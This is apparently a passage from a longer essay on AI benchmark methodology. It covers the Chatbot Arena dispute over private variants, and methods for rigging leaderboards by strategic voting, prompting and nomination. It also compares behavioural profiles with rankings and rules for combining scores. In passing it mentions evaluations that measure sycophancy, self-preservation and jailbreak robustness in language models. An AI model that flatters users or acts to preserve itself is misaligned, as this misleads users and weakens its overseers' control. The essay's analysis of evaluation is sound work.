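The best-known dispute over picking the best result concerns the voting site Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LM Arena, the name under which Raman and colleagues studied it, and is now called Arena. Visitors ask their own questions and vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. A model rated d points above another should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, so a model with a 10-point lead should win 51.4% of the time.

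A small gain in points can still move a model up several places. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the first-ranked model won only 58% of its comparisons with the twentieth. That is a gap of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place. At that spacing, the 15 points that a developer could expect to gain from picking the best of ten equal variants, with s at 10, would move a model up about five places.

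*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined the site's records from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers tested private, unnamed variants on the site before a release and could choose which one to publish. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that take images. Singh and colleagues saw no private variants from academic laboratories.

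They also tried the practice themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

The gap between the identical copies is unsurprising. The confidence intervals were about 20 points to either side, which implies a standard error of about 10 or 11 points, and two scores with that much error will differ by about 12 points on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly notes that the intervals overlap, so the scores are consistent with equal quality. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who may publish either score will publish the higher score, 1069, and many readers look only at the rank.

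Both sides have a stake. Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the project began because they suspected the site was showing a Cohere model too rarely. They disclose this, and also that they didn't tell the site the two copies were identical. The organisers were defending their own leaderboard. Much of the argument is about numbers that readers can check.

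### How much private testing could add

Singh and colleagues used simulations to estimate the benefit of testing many variants, but their paper gives inconsistent results, about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The first figure would require the variants' measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second would require about 27.

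In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the organisers object that the simulated gain depends entirely on the spread the researchers chose and mixes real differences between variants with luck. When they simulated identical submissions using the site's own data, the gain was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. By the table above, that gain implies an s of about 5, which is plausible for 3,000 votes. The larger error in Singh's experiment is plausible for models with fewer votes.

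If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good, luck would have raised the best score by about 10 points with s = 5, or 20 points with s = 10. With places three points apart, that is a gain of roughly three to seven places. So the organisers are probably right that luck alone could not add 100 points, but even 10 points would have been enough to change the order at the top of the table.

Meta's variants probably differed in quality, and the harder disagreement is about choosing among variants that really do differ. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that a company whose models are weaker overall can overtake one whose models are stronger if only the first is allowed to try many and choose. If the chosen variant really is better and the company releases it, the ranking is right about that model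 but shouldn't be read as a ranking of the companies.

The Llama 4 model tested on the leaderboard was different from the one Meta released. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement from the leaderboard site saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the "experimental" model was customised to optimise for human preference. The site then added the downloadable version. Until then, anyone choosing a model from the table would have seen the rating of a different model, which is a worse problem than a rating that is a few points too high by luck.

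### Unequal access to the questions

Each private variant also brings its developer more of the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) together received 29.7%. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the startup Reka's maximum was 3.3%. The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired.

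LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the data and that the critics' figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama and Gemma. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%), and the total of 38.6% is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also says that it deliberately shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable aim for a website, but the practice gives the leading developers more data about the test.

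Singh and colleagues measured the effect of such data by training three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in the share of training examples from the arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from the site's users, with an LLM judge comparing each answer to one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rate was 23.5% with no arena data, 42.7% with 30%, and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, scores fell slightly, from 66.5% with no arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

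The abstract describes this as a gain of up to 112%, relative to the starting rate. The absolute gain is 26 percentage points, which is still a large effect from a change of training data. This is an example of training on the test task, and the MMLU scores suggest that the gain was specific to the arena's kind of question. Training on arena data also helps because some questions repeat. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

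LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses no human votes and is not the leaderboard itself. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with LMArena's. But that correlation was measured on ordinary models and may not hold for a model trained on arena data, which might learn to score well with the LLM judge without pleasing people as much. The experiment is good evidence that training on arena data helps with arena-style questions, but weaker evidence of how many rating points it would add.

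### What the site changed

Singh and colleagues asked the site to make five changes: publish every score, including those of private variants; limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time; retire open and closed models at equal rates; show models to voters more fairly; and list every retired model.

The site adopted some of this. In a policy dated 27 May 2025, LMArena (2025) promised a public list of retired models and the release of all votes behind the leaderboard. It also introduced a "provisional" label for any model whose developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label would stay until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader "preliminary" label from 18 September 2025, which applies to every model that its developer tested anonymously before release. This rule requires "enough fresh votes" instead of a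 specific number. In July 2025 the site also began giving less weight to comparisons between models that appear often, which widened the confidence intervals.

The two most important requests remain unmet. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test multiple variants and see the results privately. When a model appears on the site before its public release, the developer must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it intends to release. This requirement directly addresses what happened with Llama 4.

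Whether the rest matters depends on which votes count toward the final rating. Hays and colleagues point out that if the site discards the private votes and rates the released model only on new ones, a developer can't benefit from luck during private testing. The label is a partial version of this, since it warns readers while new votes come in. Readers still can't learn how many variants a developer tried, and new votes don't address the extra questions the developer collected during that testing.

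### Copies, votes and prompts

Fresh votes also don't prevent the problem if a developer openly releases several near-identical models. Each copy gets its own votes, so it has its own chance of a lucky score, which Hays and colleagues call the "lottery ticket" effect. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. In simulations based on Arena's ratings from January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy, and the gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes.

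Their remedy is to make each developer rank its own models before the site counts the votes. The site then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. A developer that submits two identical copies has to rank one higher without knowing which will get the luckier score. If the lower-ranked copy scores higher, the site reduces its score to match the other's, so submitting the second copy gains the developer almost nothing. The site doesn't need to detect copies for this to work. But a developer with an open and a closed model might rank them dishonestly, so that an unlucky score for one doesn't lower the other's.

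So far, this section has assumed that voters are honest. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models to study three strategies for deliberately raising a particular model's rank. In strategic voting, people vote for whatever helps the model, even when comparing two of its rivals. In strategic prompting, people can vote honestly, but they only ask questions in a field where the model is strong. In strategic nomination, someone enters extra copies of other models to change the competition.

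All three methods exploit the fact that a Bradley-Terry ranking depends on which models take part, who votes and what they ask. Strategic voting raised models by up to 20 places when the added votes came to about 10% of the total. Prompting on the same scale and nomination with ten copies each raised models by up to 15 places. Nomination and prompting together raised one model by 45 places. These are the largest effects for any model. Typical effects were smaller, with nomination usually raising a model by one to seven places. Models just below a cluster with slightly higher ratings were the easiest to move.

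For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't try these strategies on a live leaderboard. They found that the effort required grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so an attack on it would take far more votes than one on their dataset. The smaller specialised leaderboards have about as many votes as the dataset did. The study shows that the ranking method is vulnerable, but it has no evidence that any developer has used these strategies.

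Fleisig and colleagues propose safeguards for each strategy. To limit strategic voting, a site can verify its voters and look for people whose votes always help the same model. It can also stop visitors from viewing many comparisons and voting only on the ones they choose. To limit the effect of prompting, it can group similar questions and give each group equal weight, so that submitting many questions in one language has a limited effect. Limits on similar submissions would make nomination harder. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. It reduced the largest gain through nomination from 15 places to 8 but slightly raised the average gain. Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out voters with statistically unusual patterns, which addresses only strategic voting.

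### Benchmarks that appear in one announcement

A developer can also pick the best result by choosing which benchmarks to announce. Suppose two models are tested on the same 20 benchmarks of 200 items each, and both have a true success rate of 75% on every benchmark. By chance, each model will lead on about ten, by an average of about 3.5 percentage points if the errors are independent. Each developer could then publish a table of only the benchmarks its own model won, and every number in both tables would be correct.

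*Selective reporting* means publishing only the favourable results among those obtained. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogues the 231 benchmarks in 139 model releases by 11 developers during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%.

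The figures are strong evidence that anyone comparing models from these announcements will often find few or no shared benchmarks. They are much weaker evidence that developers hide bad results, because developers with nothing to hide would produce a similar pattern. A company that sells coding agents has good reason to report different benchmarks from one that specialises in Chinese or in images. New benchmarks also take time to spread, and 28.1% of those in the dataset came out in 2025 itself. Sometimes dropping a benchmark is the responsible choice, as when OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified after finding faults in it.

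The data from Baack and colleagues are also limited because they cover companies' announcements and blog posts but not model cards, the longer technical documents that often accompany a release. A result missing from an announcement may be in the model card. To show selective reporting, a researcher would need to know which results a developer had obtained but left out of both.

Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks in announcements less as standard measurements than as material for a story about progress. The changing labels support this better than the 63.2% figure does, because a company's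 specialisation can't explain why it relabels the same test.

A reader can look for selective reporting by comparing a developer's successive announcements. If a benchmark reported for the last model is missing for the new one, the model card may give the result or a reason for dropping it. If it gives neither, an outside evaluator can run the benchmark, provided the model is publicly available. One missing benchmark is weak evidence of selective reporting, but if new models regularly did worse than their predecessors on the missing benchmarks, that would be hard to explain any other way.

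### What to ask about a published score

Readers need to know how many variants, runs and benchmarks the developer tried before publishing a figure. The number of variants matters most when the developer chose the model and measured it on the same data. If the developer chose among 27 variants on one set of items and then reported the winner's score on another, choosing among that many does not inflate the reported score.

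If a developer ran a benchmark several times, the reader should find out whether the reported score is the average or the best. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five will be about 1.2 points too high, which is more than the typical rise in the top score on SWE-bench Verified during 2025. The reader should also ask for a list of every benchmark the developer ran, including any left out of the announcement.

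The same question applies when an evaluator has tried several parsers or judges, and other people can answer it only if they have a record of the trial runs.

People outside the company often won't know how many variants it tried. A reader can still make a rough allowance, because the inflation grows slowly with that number. On average, the best score will be about 1.5 standard errors too high if the developer tried 10 equally good variants, and about 2.3 if it tried 50. If a model's lead is smaller than this inflation and its developer won't disclose the number of variants, the lead could easily be luck, and the reader should wait for a result on new items or fresh votes.

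## Choosing between a ranking and a behavioural profile

The table below repeats the results for the three invented models from earlier and adds four averages, which differ only in how much each behaviour counts.

| Invented data, 200 items per behaviour | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a correct answer when the user objects | 92% | 78% | 70% |
| Admits ignorance | 55% | 81% | 72% |
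| Refuses harmful requests | 80% | 70% | 86% |
| Average with equal weights | 75.7 | 76.3 | 76.0 |
| Average with correct answers counted twice | 79.8 | 76.8 | 74.5 |
| Average with ignorance counted twice | 70.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Average with refusals counted twice | 76.8 | 74.8 | 78.5 |

With equal weights, B comes first, 0.3 points ahead of C and 0.7 ahead of A. The standard error of the difference between two of these averages is about 2.4 points, so these leads are too small to distinguish the models. An evaluator would need nearly 10,000 items per behaviour to confirm a lead of 0.7 points. Even perfect measurement wouldn't settle the order, because it also depends on how the evaluator weights the behaviours. Each model comes first when a different behaviour counts twice. If refusals count for 35% instead of a third, and the other two behaviours share the rest equally, C overtakes B.

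Weighting every task equally is also a choice. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that a simple average over BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, gives sports understanding as much influence as causal reasoning. Weights can also arise by accident. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, grouped into six categories. Their overall pass rate counts every scenario once, so Non-Manipulation, with 239 scenarios, has about three times the weight of Robustness (resistance to jailbreaks and similar attacks), with 75. Robustness has the least influence on the total, although it was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three.

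### The case for a profile

An evaluator who publishes a behavioural profile doesn't have to decide how much each behaviour counts towards an overall score. The argument for publishing a profile has four premises: users need different things, averages hide failures, developers concentrate their effort on a single target when they are given one, and for some behaviours neither more nor less is better.

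A tutoring company may care most about whether a model keeps a correct answer, and a medical helpline about whether it admits ignorance. One ranking could still serve both if the same models were best at everything. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared 15 open-weight models on questions sorted by subject, and 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and art and sports questions. Among pairs with similar overall accuracy, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the two models typically differed by about 4.7 points within subjects. Models' relative strengths therefore vary by subject, although about 70% of the pairs kept their order, and for those a user in either field would have picked the same model.

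Models may differ more in behaviour than in reasoning. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) found in *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* that the large models they tested scored well, often perfectly, on abstract reasoning, while their scores for resisting sycophancy ran from 0.25 for Grok 4 to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B. But the test had only 21 prompts, and its only judge was Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models that scored 1.00. These results are a good reason to measure sycophancy separately, but I wouldn't use them to choose a model.

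Averages can hide failures. Burnell and colleagues describe a face classifier with 90% accuracy that misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. They also cite a breast cancer screening system that outperformed six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had caught. Petrova and Burden's results show the same problem in language models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 4.66 out of 5, but scored only 4.03 on Robustness. Scores for protecting privacy ranged from 1.22 to 5.00 across the models.

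A profile reduces this problem but does not remove it, because each figure is also an average over different situations. Splitting the data further makes each figure less certain. With 904 scenarios split across 37 behaviours, each behaviour has about 24 scenarios, and a pass rate of 80% on 24 scenarios has a standard error of about 8 points. A reader who compares two identical models on all 37 behaviours, at the usual 5% threshold, should expect about two "significant" differences by chance. Burnell and colleagues advise evaluators to choose the important breakdowns in advance, use many varied items, and correct for the number of comparisons. They also want evaluators to release the result for every item so that others can make their own breakdowns. An analysis they cite found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results fully.

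*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the premise about concentrated effort. They estimated what it costs to improve a model's performance on thousands of benchmark questions. For 50.3% of the questions, the cheapest method was fine-tuning on example answers. For 14.3% it was more pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), and the median cost for those questions was 29 times higher. If every question counts equally, a developer gains most per dollar from the questions that are cheapest to improve on. The estimates come from models with 4 billion parameters, so the ratio could be quite different for leading models.

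A profile corrects this only if people reward the behaviours that take the most effort to develop. If buyers and journalists read only two rows of a profile, developers will target those two rows. In Raman and colleagues' game, developers gain nothing from a capability with zero weight, and adding a row to a profile doesn't by itself give that row any weight.

Some behaviours have no best direction. It is useful to know how often a model reports having subjective experiences or says it suspects a test, but it isn't obvious whether more or less would be better. A ranking needs a direction, so it has to leave such behaviours out or impose one. Other behaviours, such as caution, are best in moderation. An evaluator can often score these by judging whether each response was appropriate. In one of Petrova and Burden's scenarios, a model has criticised a flawed business plan and the user claims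 experience at a startup accelerator. The model passes if it maintains the criticism and fails if it gives way to the claimed authority rather than to evidence. Higher scores are then better, but the value judgement moves from the ranking's weights to the criteria for passing.

### When the order survives and the scores don't

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends rankings on the grounds that they replicate surprisingly well, whereas absolute scores don't. The ImageNet replication is one example. Another is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers built from noisy web data to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main image classifiers of the period on it from scratch, the classifiers ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt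 nonetheless considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

Profiles consist of absolute scores, which is a problem if Hardt is right that such scores fail to replicate. C's 86% on refusals may depend more on the 200 requests in the test than on C, but C might still refuse more often than B on another 200.

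In several recent benchmarks, rankings stayed largely the same when the tasks or datasets changed. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ranked 25 entries on public tasks and again on held-back tasks. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.87, where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed. Ignoring ties, about 20 of the 300 pairs changed order. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic test of how well models handle library catalogue data, ranked an early set of models much as two collections of real texts did, with correlations of 0.877 and 0.777. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured how easily models become misaligned after fine-tuning on each of 13 datasets. The rankings from different datasets had an average correlation of 0.80, but the correlation between the rankings from one mathematical dataset and one medical dataset was only 0.33.

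Most of these comparisons use tasks that the same people built in the same way. Rankings agree less when different people design tests for the same ability. *BenchBrowser* (2026) gathered existing test items relevant to a use case and compared how models ranked on them with how they ranked on a reference set. Agreement was often much lower than the small samples could explain, and sometimes near zero or negative. The likely reason is that the tests defined the same ability differently.

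A ranking inherits faults from the scores behind it. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (2023) gives an example from coreference resolution, which means working out which words in a text refer to the same thing. On the LitBank dataset, the model LingMess scored 65.5 and the model LinkAppend scored 64.3, but the order was different on other datasets. LingMess tends to identify fewer references, which may have helped its score on LitBank because the annotators had marked only certain types.

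Hardt also notes limits to this defence of rankings. Some language models have had more training on the test tasks than others, which distorts their order, and the stable rankings of the ImageNet era don't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. The argument therefore supports ranking models on one behaviour at a time much better than it supports combining all the behaviours. An evaluator who accepts it could still publish a profile and tell readers to trust the order of models within each row more than the percentages.

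As with ImageNet, a ranking is enough for choosing between models but not for deciding whether one is safe enough. Koyejo adds in *Compass and certificate* that mistakes in these two uses affect different people. A developer who misjudges which training method is better usually wastes some training, but when a regulator wrongly accepts a model as ready, the consequences fall on other people.

### How much one number can carry

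Combining scores loses little information if they rise and fall together. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two numbers per model, combined in different proportions for each benchmark, explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could also predict a model's other scores from its scores on five benchmarks, with a median error of 3.93 points.

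These predictions are accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to order the leaders. On SWE-bench Verified, most of the rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than one point. Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't recommend abandoning the benchmarks they can predict. Running one can show where a model fails, whether it may have seen the test data, and how it handles new kinds of data. The results also influence what developers try to improve.

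Behaviours also tend to go together. In Petrova and Burden's data, 95.3% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and a single factor explained 60.2% of the variation, while the next explained 7.8%. They suggest that future evaluations might test a few well-chosen behaviours as a proxy for the rest, but acknowledge that 24 models are few for an analysis of 37 behaviours. The factor also correlated at 0.72 with an index of general capability, so the two share about half their variation.

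Petrova and Burden add that the behaviours may correlate only because developers train for all of them at once. If so, and developers began training only for the few behaviours in the reduced test, those behaviours would stop predicting the others, and the test would not reveal the change.

Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative relationship to the common factor, but the value, −0.113, is too close to zero to interpret with 24 models. Petrova and Burden take it to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preservation. However, a high score on their scale means good behaviour, so a negative relationship seems to mean the opposite. The weak relationship does suggest that an evaluator who cares about self-preservation should measure it directly.

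A factor that explains 60% of the variation among 24 very different models may explain almost none of the variation among the few a buyer is considering. The models' overall scores ranged from 2.92 to 4.66, but the top two scored 4.66 and 4.65, so everything useful for choosing between those two is in the profile. The invented models are an extreme case, with almost equal averages but differences of up to 26 points on single behaviours. A single score is most informative when models are far apart, but most reasonable tests would then rank them in the same order anyway.

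### What readers do with rankings and profiles

People can use rankings quickly. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers and concluded that they deeply distrust leaderboards but still use them as rough aids. Even this may overstate how much leaderboards matter, because five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards for language models, and seven chose models mainly on the recommendation of colleagues and other people they trusted. With only eight participants, recruited mostly through one university, the study can't show how common this is. Their requests are still informative. Seven wanted to see what each model costs, which neither a ranking nor a behavioural profile normally includes, and the study recommends breaking scores down by task.

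A ranking is reasonable to use as a coarse filter. A team that can test five models on its own work might choose them from the top 20 of a leaderboard without trusting the order within that 20. Picking the first-ranked model without testing any would be a mistake.

Publishing a profile also doesn't prevent a ranking. Petrova and Burden publish a ranking alongside results for each behaviour. Any reader can average the rows, and journalists probably will, most likely with equal weights because those need no explanation. An evaluator who refuses to choose weights therefore leaves the choice to people who have thought about it less. It seems better to publish the profile with one suggested weighting, a reason for it, and a statement of how much the weights can change before the order does. For the invented models, the evaluator would state that any of the three can come first, depending on the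 weights.

### Developers who train toward a profile

Goodhart's law applies to behavioural profiles too. Petrova and Burden have released all their scenarios, with criteria for passing and failing each one. A developer could train on them directly, or on thousands of similar conversations, which would be training on the test task. Behavioural tests may even be easier to train for than exams, because the model needs no new knowledge. It only has to learn to keep its original answer when a user in this sort of conversation claims special experience. It might not do the same in a conversation that looks nothing like the test.

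A profile limits the effect of an inflated score. Suppose the developer of Model A trains on the items about admitting ignorance and raises that score from 55% to 75%, without changing how the model behaves in real use. With equal weights, A's average rises to 82.3, six points ahead of B. A buyer who wanted a model that refuses harmful requests, and who followed the ranking, would now choose A over C because of a change unrelated to refusals. In the profile, only the score for admitting ignorance would be wrong, and it wouldn't mislead that buyer.

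Public measures can also put useful pressure on developers. As argued earlier, no developer would want to top a sycophancy leaderboard. Such a leaderboard only has to rank models on one behaviour, so evaluators can rank models separately on each behaviour in a profile and keep most of the pressure without combining scores for different behaviours.

### Rules for combining scores

Sometimes an evaluator needs a single ranking, for example to decide which three of twenty models to test further. Evaluators usually rank models by their plain average score across tasks. They could instead use the median score, or the *mean win rate*, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. A third alternative is *pairwise majority*, which ranks one model above another if it does at least as well on half or more of the tasks.

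*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compares how well these four rules resist developers who train on the test. For each model, the paper calculates the smallest number of tasks the developer would have to train on to bring the model to first place. It uses results from BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) and MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects). The table gives the median number of tasks across models, next to each rule's result on the invented data.

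| Rule | Tasks needed on BIG-Bench Hard (of 24) | Subjects needed on MMLU (of 57) | Result for the invented models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13 | 16 | B, then C, then A |
| Median | 12 | 23 | A, then B, then C |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 | Three-way tie |

If models are ranked by plain average, a model that is 10 points behind on a 24-task average needs 240 more points in total to catch up. If its developer can gain 50 points on each of its worst tasks, training on five of them is enough. Any lead over its rivals on those five offsets being behind on the others. Under mean win rate, a model gains nothing by improving further on a task where it already ranks first, so its developer has to train on many more tasks.

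Gordienko and colleagues assume the best case for the developer, in which training on a task raises its score to 100% and never harms performance on the others. Real training on leaked items may do less, so a developer would probably need to train on more tasks than they report. The medians describe typical models, which on BIG-Bench Hard are far from first place, but the developers most tempted to cheat are those already close to it. Training on five tasks or fewer would move about 44 of the 4,507 models into first place under the plain average, about 22 under mean win rate and about 15 under pairwise majority. For models near the top, mean win rate therefore still does better than the average, but it loses its advantage over pairwise majority. On MMLU, under either mean win rate or pairwise majority, no model other than the leader could reach first place by training on five subjects or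 fewer.

The study also proves that finding the cheapest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This gives little protection in practice, because the researchers found exact answers for both benchmarks with standard software.

Mean win rate has its own weakness, because it depends on which models are included. Suppose we add a Model D to the invented table, with scores of 72%, 50% and 75%. D is worse than A on every behaviour, but it beats C on the first and B on the third. A now wins six of its nine comparisons while B and C win five each, so A leads what was a three-way tie. The plain averages of A, B and C don't change. The same weakness lets people raise a model's ranking on Chatbot Arena by entering copies of other models. HELM, a suite of benchmarks run at Stanford, used mean scores instead of mean win rates for its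 2025 capabilities leaderboard, both because mean win rate depends on the models included and because it reacts strongly to small changes in scores.

No rule based only on the order of models within each task avoids all such problems. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no voting rule can always produce a ranking that meets three conditions: it places X above Y whenever every voter does, it orders X and Y using only the voters' preferences between those two, and it doesn't simply follow one voter. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) apply Arrow's result to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters. They find that the more diverse a benchmark's tasks are, the more its ranking changes in response to things that shouldn't matter, such as adding weak models. In the invented data, each behaviour puts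 the models in a different order, which is as diverse as three tasks can be, and pairwise majority produces a circle instead of a ranking.

An evaluator also has to set the weights. Haupt and colleagues ask which weights would give developers the best incentives. In their model, an evaluator publishes the weights and a developer then decides where to spend its effort. For a single behaviour, the best weight is

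w × x / (x + r × s),

where w is the behaviour's value to society, x is how easily the developer can improve it, s is the variance of the noise in the score, and r is how strongly the developer dislikes risk. Suppose two behaviours both have a value of 1 and r × s is also 1. If x is 4 for one and 1 for the other, their weights are 0.8 and 0.5. Noise lowers a weight because a developer is less willing to invest in an improvement that the score might not show.

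The formula improves on weighting by importance alone, but it is meant to direct effort, not to describe the models. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe shouldn't discount a dangerous behaviour because developers find it hard to fix. The weights also depend heavily on whose values go into w. Haupt and colleagues used workers' preferences about which tasks AI should take over or assist with. On that measure, every maths question they compared was worth less than at least one general-knowledge question. Scientists or consumers might well value the questions differently.

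With four rules and four sets of weights, an evaluator who had already seen the invented results could put any of the three models first and give a respectable reason for it. A rule that resists gaming by developers doesn't stop evaluators from adjusting a test until it gives the result they want, so the evaluator has to fix the rule and the weights before the results exist.

### Grade bands

Grade bands are a compromise between a ranking and a profile of exact percentages. The evaluator sorts models into a few levels, either overall or for each behaviour, and doesn't order the models within a level. This suits results like Petrova and Burden's, where the models ranked 6th to 18th span only 0.55 points on the five-point scale. Putting all 13 of these models in one band would lose no reliable information, because their order also depends on the measure used. Petrova and Burden order models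 by pass rate, which puts Grok 4.1 in 8th place, but ordering by mean score would put it 11th.

An evaluator can sort models into bands by grouping those the data can't separate or by setting fixed score thresholds. Xu and colleagues took the first approach when they put 13 models in the leading tier of SWE-bench Verified. Such groups depend only on comparisons between models, so they can stay the same when the items get harder, but they don't show whether the leading group is good enough. Fixed thresholds do show this, but they rely on absolute scores. If the evaluator replaces the items with harder ones, every model may drop a band without having changed.

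Fixed bands also need more data than they seem to. Suppose a score of 80% or more is high, 65% to 80% is middle, and anything lower is low. If the evaluator assigns a band only when the whole 95% confidence interval lies inside it, four of the nine results in the invented table get a band. A is high on keeping correct answers and low on admitting ignorance, and C is middle on admitting ignorance and high on refusals. B gets no band on any measure. Four times as many items would settle only two of the remaining five results, because the other three are too close to a threshold. The evaluator should report those three as "middle or high" instead of choosing one band.

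Reporting scores in bands changes developers' incentives. With a threshold at 80%, for example, a developer whose model scores 90% gains nothing from another point, which removes some pointless competition at the top. A developer whose model scores 79% has a strong reason to find one more point by any means available, so evaluators should be most suspicious of scores just above a threshold.

That pressure is easier to accept when the threshold reflects a practical decision, such as the lowest refusal rate at which a company would release a model. Buyers can then set a minimum for each behaviour instead of assigning weights. A buyer who requires at least "middle" on everything would reject A for its 55% on admitting ignorance, whatever its scores on the other two behaviours.

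## Deciding what to publish and what to keep private

An evaluator has to decide how much of the test to publish. Publishing all of it lets outsiders check the work, but it also lets developers train on the items. The evaluator can decide separately for each part of the test, and some parts help outsiders much more than they help developers.

| Part | What outsiders can check | What developers can do with it |
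|---|---|---|
| Construct | Whether the test is about something they care about | Decide which abilities to work on |
| Design: how the evaluator wrote the items, and the evidence that they measure the construct | Whether the items could support the claims | Write similar training material |
| Sample items | The quality of those few items | Learn the format and style |
| All items and answers | Every fault, by rerunning the whole test | Train on the items themselves |
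| Grader and formula | Whether good answers get good marks | Train for whatever the grader rewards |
| Results for each item | Error bars and the effect of other weights | Find out which items their model fails |
| Final scores | The order of the models, and little else | Keep whichever variant scores best |

Publishing the construct carries almost no risk. If a developer learns that a test is about admitting ignorance and makes its model admit ignorance more often, the evaluator should be pleased. Publishing results for each item also carries little risk if the items stay private. The evaluator can list them by number, and outsiders can still recompute the error bars or notice ten items that every model either passes as a group or fails as a group, which may be ten wordings of one question. Deciding whether to publish the items themselves is harder.

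### Why hidden tasks can broaden a developer's effort

The usual reason for hiding items is to stop developers from training on them. Hiding them may also change what developers choose to work on. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer, with a fixed set of tasks weighted by how much each matters to society. The evaluator wants a model with the highest weighted average score across all the tasks, but knows only some of them. The developer wants the highest published score, and may know of tasks that the evaluator doesn't.

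The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and compute the score. The developer then builds a model. Finally, the evaluator chooses the tasks, at random if that was the announced method, and publishes the score.

If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the score depends only on that list, so the developer gains nothing by improving at anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that if the list leaves out part of the universe of tasks, there are always cases in which the developer's best choice is not the best one for society. They construct such a case by adding a missing task that matters a great deal and that a model the developer didn't choose does best. This shows that a loss is possible but doesn't show that it is large. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two numbers per model explained most of the variation across many benchmarks, so improving at the listed tasks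 may often help with the missing ones.

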